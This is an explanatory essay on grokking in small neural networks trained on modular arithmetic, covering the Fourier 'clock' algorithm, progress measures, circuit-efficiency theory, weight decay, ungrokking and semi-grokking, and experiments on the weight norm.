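# Grokking, weight decay and circuit efficiency as evidence that neural networks prefer simple solutions

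## What is grokking, and what changes inside the network when it happens?

Grokking is a delayed form of generalisation in neural networks. A network first fits its training examples perfectly while failing on examples it has not seen. After much more training, it answers those correctly too. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the effect in small networks trained on arithmetic tables and gave it its name.

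Grokking is interesting beyond arithmetic because the network moves from one solution to another even though both fit the training data, so something other than the data must favour the second. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that one such network ends up with. They speculate that part of the explanation is that neural networks generally tend towards "simpler" solutions (their quotation marks).

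### Fitting the data and generalising from it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. In the tasks below, it takes in a pair of symbols and returns a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer. To train the network, researchers measure a loss on a training set of examples with known answers, nudge all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. They set aside the remaining examples as a test set (or validation set), which has no influence on the weights.

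The usual loss for such tasks is cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the right logit and the others grows, even when every training answer is already right. An easy way to widen this gap is to increase the weights, which makes the logits larger. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step, which penalises a large weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

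A network's success on the test set needs explaining because many settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly but disagree about everything outside it. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) put it in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the data underdetermine the choice, so the learning algorithm has to choose among them. Ordinary networks are also able to memorise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard image classifiers reached zero training error on pictures with randomly assigned labels, where there was no pattern to find and test performance stayed at chance. When a network could have stored its training set as a lookup table but ends up with a general rule, whatever in the training process produces that outcome is its inductive bias.

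*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that a very flexible model generalises well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions among those that fit the data, and that decades-old theory already explains this. Sterkenburg and colleagues respond to accounts like this that a property such as low norm counts as simplicity only under an interpretation, and that no theorem links it to generalisation. Grokking is useful for examining this disagreement because the two competing solutions appear one after the other in the same network.

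### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained networks on tables of binary operations. A binary operation, such as addition, takes two elements and returns a third, and its table lists the result for every pair. The network trained on a random part of the table and had to fill in the rest, which they compare to solving a Sudoku. Each element was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 and 6 are neighbours, for example, only from the equations in the training set.

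The network was a two-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in language models, with about 400,000 weights outside its embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each symbol). In the run that opens the paper, the operation was division modulo 97, which uses only the remainders left after dividing by 97. The full table has 9,312 entries, and half of them were used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000 and came near perfect only at about step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, as the network became more confident in wrong answers, and then began to fall again.

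The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured how many steps the network took to reach 99% validation accuracy on the group S5, whose 120 elements are the ways of reordering five objects. With around 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time by 40 to 50%. With much more data, the training and validation curves stayed close together and the delay mostly vanished. On some tables, the network never generalised within the training budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its training entries, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

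They also used S5 to compare ways of training. Adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights back towards their random starting values, instead of towards zero, also helped, but somewhat less. Power and colleagues concluded that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because near-zero weights suit small algorithmic tasks.

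The first grokking paper provides evidence that weight decay helps a great deal, but also that delayed generalisation can happen without it. Most of the experiments used weight decay, but the headline run on division did not. According to an appendix, the team switched it off for that run and allowed a million steps to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Any account that attributes grokking entirely to weight decay has to account for this result.

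### The algorithm that the network ends up with

Accuracy curves cannot show what replaced the memorised answers. The original paper contained one hint. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of networks that had learned modular addition, the numbers sometimes lay along a loop, and the loop was clearer after training with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues went much further and worked out the network's algorithm from its weights.

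They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and a weight decay of 1. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, each done in a single step. All five runs, which started from different random weights, fitted the training set early and generalised after roughly 10,000 epochs. The detailed analysis covers one of these runs.

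The algorithm is easiest to understand as addition on a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), who named it "Clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza*, give the example of a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1. Adding the angles gives the remainder automatically, because a full turn returns to the starting point. The network does this on several faces at once, each with 113 marks. On the face with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so going from a to a + 1 means moving k marks along. The main run used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With w = 2πk/113, the steps for each frequency are as follows.

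1. The embedding turns a and b into positions on the circle: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network (its attention heads and the layer of neurons after them) multiplies these together to get the position of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compare that position with the position of c:
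   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

The cosine in step 3 equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. On the face with frequency 14, the number 50 sits 22/113 of a turn round, because 14 × 50 = 700 leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113. The number 80 sits at 103/113. Adding the two gives 125/113, and subtracting the full turn leaves 12/113, which is where 17 sits. The sum also lands on 17 on the other four faces, so if all five count equally, answer 17 scores 5. Answer 18 is off by one, and its cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which total about −2.0.

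One frequency would in principle be enough, since the right answer always has the highest cosine, but the margins would be tiny. With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answers 9 and 25 each score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Frequency 35 gives both of them −0.99, and over all five frequencies each totals about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer. The larger margin matters in training because the loss depends on how far the right logit exceeds the others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a decent margin, and reports about that many in trained transformers.

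Researchers disagree about step 2. Zhong and colleagues reported that some very similar networks average the two positions instead of adding the angles, a method they called "Pizza". In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that both kinds of network have the same geometry, which matches averaging. They conclude that the Clock mechanism, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise naturally in practice. The dispute does not affect the circular embeddings or the small set of frequencies, which matter most here because they make the solution work on pairs the network never trained on.

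### How good is the evidence for the algorithm?

It is easy to read too much into waves found in a network, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account by ablation, which means deleting or replacing part of a network and measuring how the loss changes.

They first wrote the logits as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly. Deleting all the other frequencies together lowered it by 70%, so those frequencies were slightly harming the predictions. They then ran a similar test one stage earlier, on the neuron activations, where the cosine and sine of each key frequency give ten directions in total. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 113 answers (about 4.73).

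The fit is close but imperfect: a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a single frequency. But replacing the real logits with the cosine formula improved the test loss, which suggests that the formula missed nothing important. The other four runs used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones, and passed the same ablations. The frequencies a network learns seem to depend on its random starting weights, but the method was the same across runs.

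### Three phases behind one jump

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and look for its beginnings. They define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy still looks stuck:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls once the general algorithm is taking shape, even if other parts of the network are still spoiling the answers.
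- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training set when the key frequencies, and only those, are gone. A memorised solution should be spread over all frequencies and hardly suffer from the deletion. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the general algorithm for its training answers.

These measures separate two kinds of circuit, which are internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits. A memorising circuit is right on the training examples but wrong on most others, while a generalising circuit is right on both. In the main run, the two measures divide training into three phases.

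| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat, still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The middle row is surprising because the network spends those 8,000 epochs building the circuit that will later solve the test set, while the ordinary curves show no sign of it. Test accuracy jumps afterwards, during cleanup. Until then, the memorising circuit also contributes to the logits, and on unfamiliar pairs its contributions are noise large enough to outweigh the right answer. When they shrink, the test loss falls sharply, so accuracy changes more abruptly than the network itself does.

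*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) also suggests that much of the structure needed to generalise forms before a network does so, this time in simple feed-forward networks trained on modular addition. Some were trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalised, but their wave-like weights were still almost correctly aligned. The researchers extracted the phases of these weights (how far each wave is shifted) and used them to build cleaned-up models, which reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the original networks. The method also achieved substantial accuracy with ordinary networks that had fitted their training data but not yet grokked.

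Both results rest on hindsight to some degree. Restricted loss uses frequencies that researchers can identify only from the finished network, and the tidied-up models contain clean waves because the researchers put them there. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come. Still, it seems well supported that the general mechanism is present before the test score improves.

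### What the falling weight norm suggests

Nanda and colleagues tracked the sum of squared weights as well as the losses. It falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. By cleanup, the training loss is close to zero and can barely improve, but weight decay still shrinks the weights at every step. They think weight decay drives both phases. The finished generalising circuit solves the task with a smaller sum of squared weights than the memorising circuit, so the network can remove the memorising circuit and reduce the total without doing worse on the training set. Networks in this set-up also failed to grok without weight decay or some other regulariser, which fits this interpretation. Varma and colleagues later developed the idea into a theory of circuit efficiency.

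Even if the norm falls while a circuit forms, something else could be causing the switch between circuits and lowering the norm as a side effect. The norm also doesn't always fall as a network starts to generalise. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with weight decay of 2. The norm kept growing through the first stage of generalisation, even though the test loss was already dropping sharply. They think weight decay was still pruning the weaker frequencies in each neuron, but the dominant frequency grew enough to outweigh the pruning. If they are right, the total norm is a poor measure of what weight decay is doing.

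To test directly whether the weight norm is a cause of grokking or a by-product, one can fix the norm and see whether grokking still happens. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) did this for addition modulo 59 in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained a small network without fixing the norm and recorded its norm when it grokked, about 54.6. In new runs, they waited until the network had memorised its training set, then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

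| Norm held at | Median steps to grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 of the free value | 1,492 |
| the free value | 4,077 |
| 1.15 times the free value | 13,426 |
| 1.30 times the free value | 27,925 |

The network grokked at all of these norms, so generalisation does not require the norm to fall to some threshold. But when the norm was held 30% above the free value, grokking took almost seven times as long, and anyone who stopped training at 20,000 steps would have concluded that the network never generalises. Rescaling the norm once and then letting it drift back changed almost nothing. The level of the norm therefore has a causal effect on timing, at least in networks like these. The effect was much weaker in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network. Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not use layer normalisation.

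In these runs, the rescaling cancels the shrinkage from weight decay at each step, but the generalising solution still replaces the memorised one. Because the norm is fixed, the memorising and generalising circuits still have to share a limited amount of weight. The experiment does not settle whether the generalising circuit prevails because it produces larger logits from the same amount of weight.

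## Why would weight decay favour the general solution over the memorised one?

One answer is that the general solution produces larger logits from the same weight norm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls this property efficiency and bases a theory of grokking on it.

Nanda and colleagues sketched this idea in an appendix of speculations. They argued that a memorised solution becomes more complex as the training set grows, while the general rule does not, so their complexities "must cross at some point". They added that a fair comparison holds the training loss fixed, because any solution can have small weights if its answers are unconfident enough. Varma and colleagues later made the idea precise enough to test, and in testing it they found two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

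### Two pressures on every circuit

With weight decay, training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

The constant α sets the strength of the weight decay. Even when a circuit already fits every training example, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy, but the larger weights needed to produce them increase the second term. Each circuit therefore has a size at which these two effects balance, and that size is larger for a more efficient circuit. If two circuits both fit the training data, the network can lower its loss by moving weight from the less efficient one to the more efficient one, even long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

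That alone would not produce a delay. The theory needs three ingredients:

1. The network can contain a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit develops more slowly.

To check that these are sufficient for grokking, Varma and colleagues simulated it without a neural network. They used two fixed lookup tables. Both tables give a logit of 1 to the right answer on training examples. On test examples, the "general" table still gives 1 to the right answer, while the "memorising" table gives it to a wrong one. Gradient descent adjusts only two multipliers, w_G and w_M, which scale the tables before their logits are added. The cross-entropy on the training set depends only on the sum of the multipliers, but test accuracy depends on which is larger.

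To control the speed of learning, they made each multiplier the product of two factors. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the other, so a multiplier with tiny factors grows very slowly at first. One factor always starts at 0, and the table below gives the starting value of the other.

| Simulation | Norm of general and memorising circuit at equal logits | Starting factor, general and memorising | Result |
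|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 and 2 | 0.005 and 1 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| General circuit less efficient | 4 and 2 | 0.005 and 1 | Test loss never falls |
| Both equally fast | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Test loss falls at once, with no grokking |

In the first run, the general circuit has only begun to grow noticeably by step 2,500. It then takes over from the memorising one, and the total norm falls. The simulation shows that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. Varma and colleagues chose the numbers by hand, so it doesn't show that real networks have them. Nanda and colleagues had already found the general circuit for modular addition and shown that it keeps developing after the network has fitted its training set, but the efficiency claim still needed evidence.

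The theory also assumes that the general circuit is learned slowly, without explaining why. Varma discussed possible reasons with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. A network can memorise one example at a time, and each one helps by itself. The parts of a general circuit may be useful only in combination, so the gradient strengthens each one only slightly until the others have grown. Varma regards this explanation as plausible but still poorly understood.

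### Why memorising becomes more expensive

Suppose one network has trained to convergence on a set of examples, and a second trains on the same set plus one more example. On average, the second cannot be more efficient than the first. If it were, its solution would also have been better on the smaller set, and training should have found it for the first network.

A general rule already gets a new training example right, so it doesn't have to change, and its efficiency stays the same however many examples are added. A memorised solution almost always gets the new example wrong. Changing it to fit the example takes extra weight, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows.

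Memorising a handful of examples presumably requires smaller weights than building an algorithm for modular addition. If so, there is a number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. They expect a network to grok if it trains on many more examples than this, and to go on memorising, however long it trains, if it has far fewer. They add that when a table has few possible inputs, even nearly all of it may fall short of the critical size. This might be why some of Power and colleagues' networks failed to generalise with 95% of a table, though those networks might instead have needed much longer training.

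The critical dataset size depends on the relative efficiency of the two solutions, not on the strength of the weight decay. The theory therefore predicts that stronger weight decay will speed up the switch to the general solution without changing the critical size. This is a risky prediction, since one might expect stronger weight decay to make the network switch with less data.

### How the weight divides between two circuits

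It is less obvious whether the more efficient circuit should take over completely or just get a larger share. Varma and colleagues prove a theorem about this for their simplified model, and the simulation's numbers illustrate it.

Let P be a circuit's norm when its multiplier is 1. The model assumes that with multiplier w, the norm becomes w^(1/κ) × P, where κ (kappa) describes how quickly logits grow with the weights. This comes from a simple network with κ layers, in which doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. The simulation uses κ = 1.2, so a circuit's squared norm is P² × w^(5/3). With P = 1 for the general circuit and P = 2 for the memorising one, the best division follows in three steps.

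1. Both circuits give identical logits on the training set, so the cross-entropy depends only on w_G + w_M. We can hold this sum fixed and look for the division with the smallest penalty.
2. The cost of increasing a multiplier slightly is proportional to P² × w^(2/3).
3. At the best division this cost is the same for both circuits, since otherwise moving some weight across would help. So w_G^(2/3) = 4 × w_M^(2/3), which gives w_G = 8 × w_M.

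The general circuit's multiplier is eight times the memorising circuit's. If the multipliers have to add up to 9, for example, splitting them 8 and 1 gives a total squared norm of 36, compared with about 38.9 if only the general circuit is used and about 156 if only the memorising one is. Keeping a little memorisation lowers the total because a second circuit adds very little to the squared norm when its multiplier is small.

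When the exponent q in the penalty is greater than κ, the theorem implies that each multiplier is proportional to P^(−qκ/(q − κ)). Ordinary weight decay has q = 2, so with κ = 1.2 each multiplier is proportional to P^(−3). The constant α does not appear in either expression, as the argument about the critical size requires.

If κ is 2 or more, the extra weight decay penalty for strengthening a circuit no longer rises as the circuit grows. It is then best to put all the weight in the more efficient circuit.

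| Norm of memorising circuit (general = 1) | General to memorising weight, κ = 1.2 | κ above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 8 | memorising only |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | one or the other, no mixture |
| 1.5 | 3.4 to 1 | general only |
| 2 | 8 to 1 | general only |

The row with equal norms corresponds to the critical dataset size. At that size, a network should either settle on one circuit or keep an even mixture of both, depending on κ.

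The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the circuits produce identical training logits. This makes them interchangeable with respect to the cross-entropy, but real circuits are not. Varma pointed out to Filan that the simplified model implies a jump from 0% to 100% test accuracy when the general logits overtake the memorising ones. Real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because the general circuit is more confident about some inputs than others. Varma also called the model's independent circuits "completely unrealistic", as in practice the two overlap heavily in the weights they use. He defends the model on the grounds that it predicts well.

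### Testing the theory

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on small transformers that learned addition modulo 113, the same task that Nanda and colleagues had analysed.

In "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency", Varma et al. compared the parameter norms that memorising and general circuits need to produce similar logits. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to find. To isolate the general circuit, they trained networks on large parts of the modular addition table and kept those in which more than 95% of the logits' norm came from the waves of the Fourier algorithm. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random starting weights. Memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm as the dataset grew, while the norm of the general ones stayed flat.

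This is the most direct evidence for the theory, although random labels may exaggerate the weight norm that memorising requires. In the real table, a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a network can store both together. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) allowed for this in its memorisation test by giving both orders the same random label. This adjustment would change the norm required, but the norm would probably still rise with the number of examples.

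Norms in ordinary grokking runs also fit the theory. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports 14 runs with a clear delay, and in all of them the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised without weight decay and ended with a larger norm than they started with. That counts against any claim that the norm has to fall below its starting value, but the theory is about whether the general solution has a smaller norm than the memorised one.

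If the balance between the circuits depends on the amount of data, removing data should reverse grokking, an effect called ungrokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table until they were perfect, then continued training them on a small part of it, which they already got entirely right. When that part had fewer than a certain number of examples, the networks lost the general solution. Their accuracy on the rest of the table fell from near perfect to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

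Ungrokking is a kind of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on something else. Here, though, the theory predicted a sharp threshold, and removing examples was enough to cause the loss. The result is also hard to explain under some rival accounts, such as the view that grokking is just the moment when a network learns the right representation. That view doesn't make clear why a network would later lose it.

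The researchers repeated the ungrokking experiment with different amounts of weight decay. The curves of final accuracy against dataset size almost coincided, as predicted. On most of nine other tasks, the threshold dataset size also did not depend on weight decay. The theory predicts that a threshold exists and that weight decay does not change it, but it does not predict the threshold's value.

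Near the critical dataset size, a network might end up with a mixture of circuits and get only some test examples right, which is called semi-grokking. The team trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly finished in this state, one of them with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then jumped to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped.

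Semi-grokking is weaker support than the other three results. The theory allowed it but didn't require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partial solutions would have become complete with more training. Semi-grokking is also hard to reconcile with the idea that κ counts layers, because a transformer should then have a κ of at least 2, and the theorem would rule out mixtures. I would therefore treat the theorem as an illustration of how circuits can share weight, not as a model of these networks.

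Huang and colleagues reproduced semi-grokking and found that the critical dataset size depends on the size of the network as well as the task. They trained eleven networks for each combination of width and dataset size. Networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to reach near-perfect test accuracy, while networks of width 32 needed about 4,000.

### Is there really one critical size?

Varma and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the theory, including that nobody knows what algorithm a network uses to memorise. In a network that contains both circuits, they measure the part of the logits that fits the Fourier algorithm and count the rest as memorisation. They warn that this probably overstates the general circuit's contribution, because both circuits favour the same answers on training examples and some of the memorising logits look like waves. The main tests mostly avoid this problem, because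 the efficiency test uses networks with only one kind of circuit and the ungrokking and semi-grokking tests rely on accuracy.

The variation between runs is harder to dismiss. Networks with different random starting weights end up with circuits of quite different efficiency, even when they all generalise. Varma and colleagues suggest that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others. When Filan asked why gradient descent wouldn't find the most efficient circuit, Varma replied that it doesn't seem able to from every starting point. Weight decay can only shift weight between circuits that training has found.

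This probably also explains the largest discrepancy in the results. Networks in the ungrokking experiment ended with about 70% test accuracy when they had roughly 800 to 1,000 examples, while a semi-grokking network reached the same accuracy with about 2,000. If both experiments measured a single critical size, these numbers should agree. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

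Another of their results supports this explanation. On small datasets, networks that started from a general solution always converged to a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so a better solution existed that training from scratch did not reach. The theory seems to be right about which solution has the lower loss, but less reliable about which solution a given run will reach.

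### What happens with other amounts of data and other moduli

Nanda and colleagues had earlier varied the amount of training data and the modulus. Their results are a useful check on this theory because they did not design the experiments to test it. With modulus 113, networks trained on 30 to 50% of the table grokked. Those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately, and those trained on 10 or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

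Varma and colleagues' network with 1,532 examples generalised after 18 million epochs, so we can't conclude that 20% of the table, or about 2,550 examples, is below the critical size. Because the delay grows extremely fast as the data shrinks, a run of ordinary length can't distinguish a network that will never generalise from one that needs much longer.

With plenty of data, networks generalise immediately more because they learn the general circuit quickly than because that circuit is efficient. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) found that beyond a certain amount of data, the number of steps needed to generalise in modular addition fell from 3,500 to 500, while the number needed to memorise hardly changed. The general circuit is then no longer slow to learn compared with the memorising one, so the third ingredient is missing.

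The same explanation fits Nanda and colleagues' runs with modulus 401. Networks trained on 30% of the table, about 48,000 examples, generalised immediately at every weight decay from 0.3 to 8. They still did so with 20% of the table, but with 5 or 10% they memorised and never generalised. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. It extrapolates from smaller moduli to predict that no network of any size will grok consistently with a prime modulus above about 168.

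The difficult case is modulus 53, where networks trained on 30% of the table, about 840 examples, never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did grok at 5. Nanda and colleagues suggested that such a small table is easy to memorise, so it takes stronger weight decay to favour the general solution. Varma and colleagues' theory rules this out, because if the general circuit is more efficient at a weight decay of 5, it is also more efficient at 1.

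Training time could reconcile the two. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove that training with very weak weight decay has two stages. The network first settles on a solution much as it would without weight decay, then drifts slowly towards a smaller norm. The drift takes time inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay. If this applies to Nanda and colleagues' networks, a weight decay of 1 would need about five times as many epochs as a weight decay of 5, and the runs may have stopped too early.

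I think this is likely, given how long some of the semi-grokking runs took, but the modulus-53 runs do not establish it. A better test would be to take a network that had grokked at a weight decay of 5 and keep training it on the same examples at a weight decay of 1. The network would already have the general circuit, so slow learning could not explain a failure. If the theory is right, the network should keep generalising. A return to memorising would mean that the strength of weight decay affects which solution the network settles on, which the theory rules out.

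## Does grokking need weight decay, and what kind of simplicity does it reward?

Circuit efficiency explains grokking only if something penalises a large weight norm. But the network in Power and colleagues' main example grokked without weight decay, late in a run of a million steps.

### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues tried other forms of regularisation on modular addition, which discourage some of the solutions that fit the data. Their networks did not grok without regularisation. Some grokked with dropout, which switches off a random selection of activations at each step, but none grokked with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. These failures don't rule out grokking as late as in Power and colleagues' run.

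*When Data Falls Short* makes the bolder claim that its experiments refute the link between grokking and weight decay, because networks generalised with no weight decay and a rising norm. But those networks were trained by distillation. The researchers first trained a teacher network until it had grokked arithmetic modulo 113, then trained a second network on arithmetic modulo 107, partly to match the teacher's output probabilities. Without the teacher, a network with 30% of the table and no weight decay had not grokked after 15,000 steps. The experiment does not show that the network would have found the general solution unaided, since the teacher may have pushed it towards that solution, as weight decay usually does.

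The same paper suggests that weight decay mainly prevents a numerical problem. When the correct answer's logit is much larger than the others, a computer can round that answer's probability to exactly 1. The gradient then vanishes and training stalls, which could explain why unregularised networks get stuck. The researchers replaced the softmax function with one that avoids this problem, but without a teacher or weight decay their network still did not grok within 15,000 steps.

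According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha also reported grokking on real data, in the form of handwritten digits and film reviews, without weight decay and while the weight norm grew.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input has one core feature, which always matches the label but is very faint, and many nuisance features, which are pure noise. The model's output is

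u × v × (core feature) + w · (nuisance features)

where u, v and the list w are the weights. The nuisance weights adjust quickly, and chance correlations with the labels let them fit most of the training examples. The product uv grows slowly because the core feature is faint. With 400 examples, 395 nuisance features and no weight decay, the model still reached 95% test accuracy, long after it had fitted the training set.

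Weight decay can even prevent grokking in this model. Training converges to a solution in which the core feature supplies a fraction 1 − λ/(εq) of the label, or zero if that is negative. Here λ is the weight decay, ε is the strength of the core feature, and q is the share of the labels' variation that the nuisance features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, q is about 0.1. If ε is 0.01, a weight decay of only 0.001 reduces the fraction to zero.

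However, the model groks without weight decay for a reason that does not apply in Varma and colleagues' theory. With fewer nuisance features than examples, the noise cannot fit the labels exactly, so the training loss keeps favouring the core feature even when training accuracy is high. When there are more nuisance features than examples, the noise can fit every label, and test accuracy ends at chance. The model therefore groks without weight decay only when the memorised solution fits the data less well than the general one.

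### Can gradient descent replace weight decay?

Varma and colleagues argue that grokking can happen without weight decay because gradient descent has a regularising effect of its own. Such an effect has been proved for linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy on data they can separate. Their weights grow without limit, because larger logits always lower the loss, but the direction of the weights approaches the one that gives the largest margin for a given norm. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one, on the training example where that gap is smallest. A large margin for a given norm is very close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

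If something similar holds in the networks that grok, the total norm can rise while the network moves towards a more efficient solution, so a rising norm would not be evidence against the theory. The process would also be extremely slow, because the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially as the margin grows. That fits a switch that takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

The weakness of the reply is that one could credit any unexplained generalisation to a hidden regulariser. Two experiments would make it testable:

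- Train networks without weight decay until they grok, and track the training margin divided by the norm raised to the power κ, the exponent from Varma and colleagues' model. The reply predicts that this ratio rises as the network generalises, whatever the norm does.
- Repeat the ungrokking experiment without weight decay. An implicit preference for efficiency should eventually destroy the general solution there too.

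The second experiment is more demanding. If the network kept generalising for as long as unregularised grokking takes, the implicit effect would have to be very weak or favour something other than efficiency.

### Is the weight norm a cause or a by-product?

Whether grokking needs weight decay is a separate question from how weight decay works. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, varied the strength of weight decay in one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97 from half the addition table, with ten runs at each strength.

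| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | none within 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | none within 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 | none |

For weight decays between 0.1 and 1, the time to grok is roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay. Extrapolating gives about 120,000 steps at 0.01 and more than a million at 0.001, so the runs with weak weight decay may have failed only because they stopped at 15,000 steps. At 2 and above, the penalty keeps the network from building the high-norm memorised solution. That upper limit must depend on the set-up, since Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised with a weight decay of 8 when the modulus was 401.

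The paper's formula for the delay is

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(squared norm at memorisation / squared norm after grokking)

where γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks per step. Over ten runs, the formula gave an average of 1,251 steps, and the measured delay averaged 1,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A quantity that shrinks at a steady rate takes that long to get from the first value to the second whether or not it causes anything.

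Truong and colleagues' fixed-norm experiment is better evidence of a cause, because they set the norm themselves. Between 0.85 and 1.25 times the free norm, each increase of 0.1 times the free norm roughly doubled the time to grok. They also varied the learning rate, which scales each update, and an eightfold increase shortened the time to grok by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm. Holding the norm low sped up grokking no more than stronger weight decay did, but no amount of weight decay reproduced the long delays at high norms.

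*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation. An update of a given size changes large weights proportionally less than small ones. Lyle and colleagues therefore argue that grokking depends on the effective learning rate, which for the common Adam optimiser is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. On this view, weight decay helps by keeping the network easy to change, so that new internal features can replace the ones it relied on to memorise the training data.

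They tested this by training a one-block transformer for a million steps on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117. They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, first letting the norm vary and then periodically rescaling the weights to their original norm. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently. Networks with a free norm needed strong weight decay to match them, and were affected more by the learning rate than by the weight decay. In a variant with layer normalisation, they could also trigger grokking after several hundred thousand steps by raising the learning rate to 0.01, but not by raising it to 0.001.

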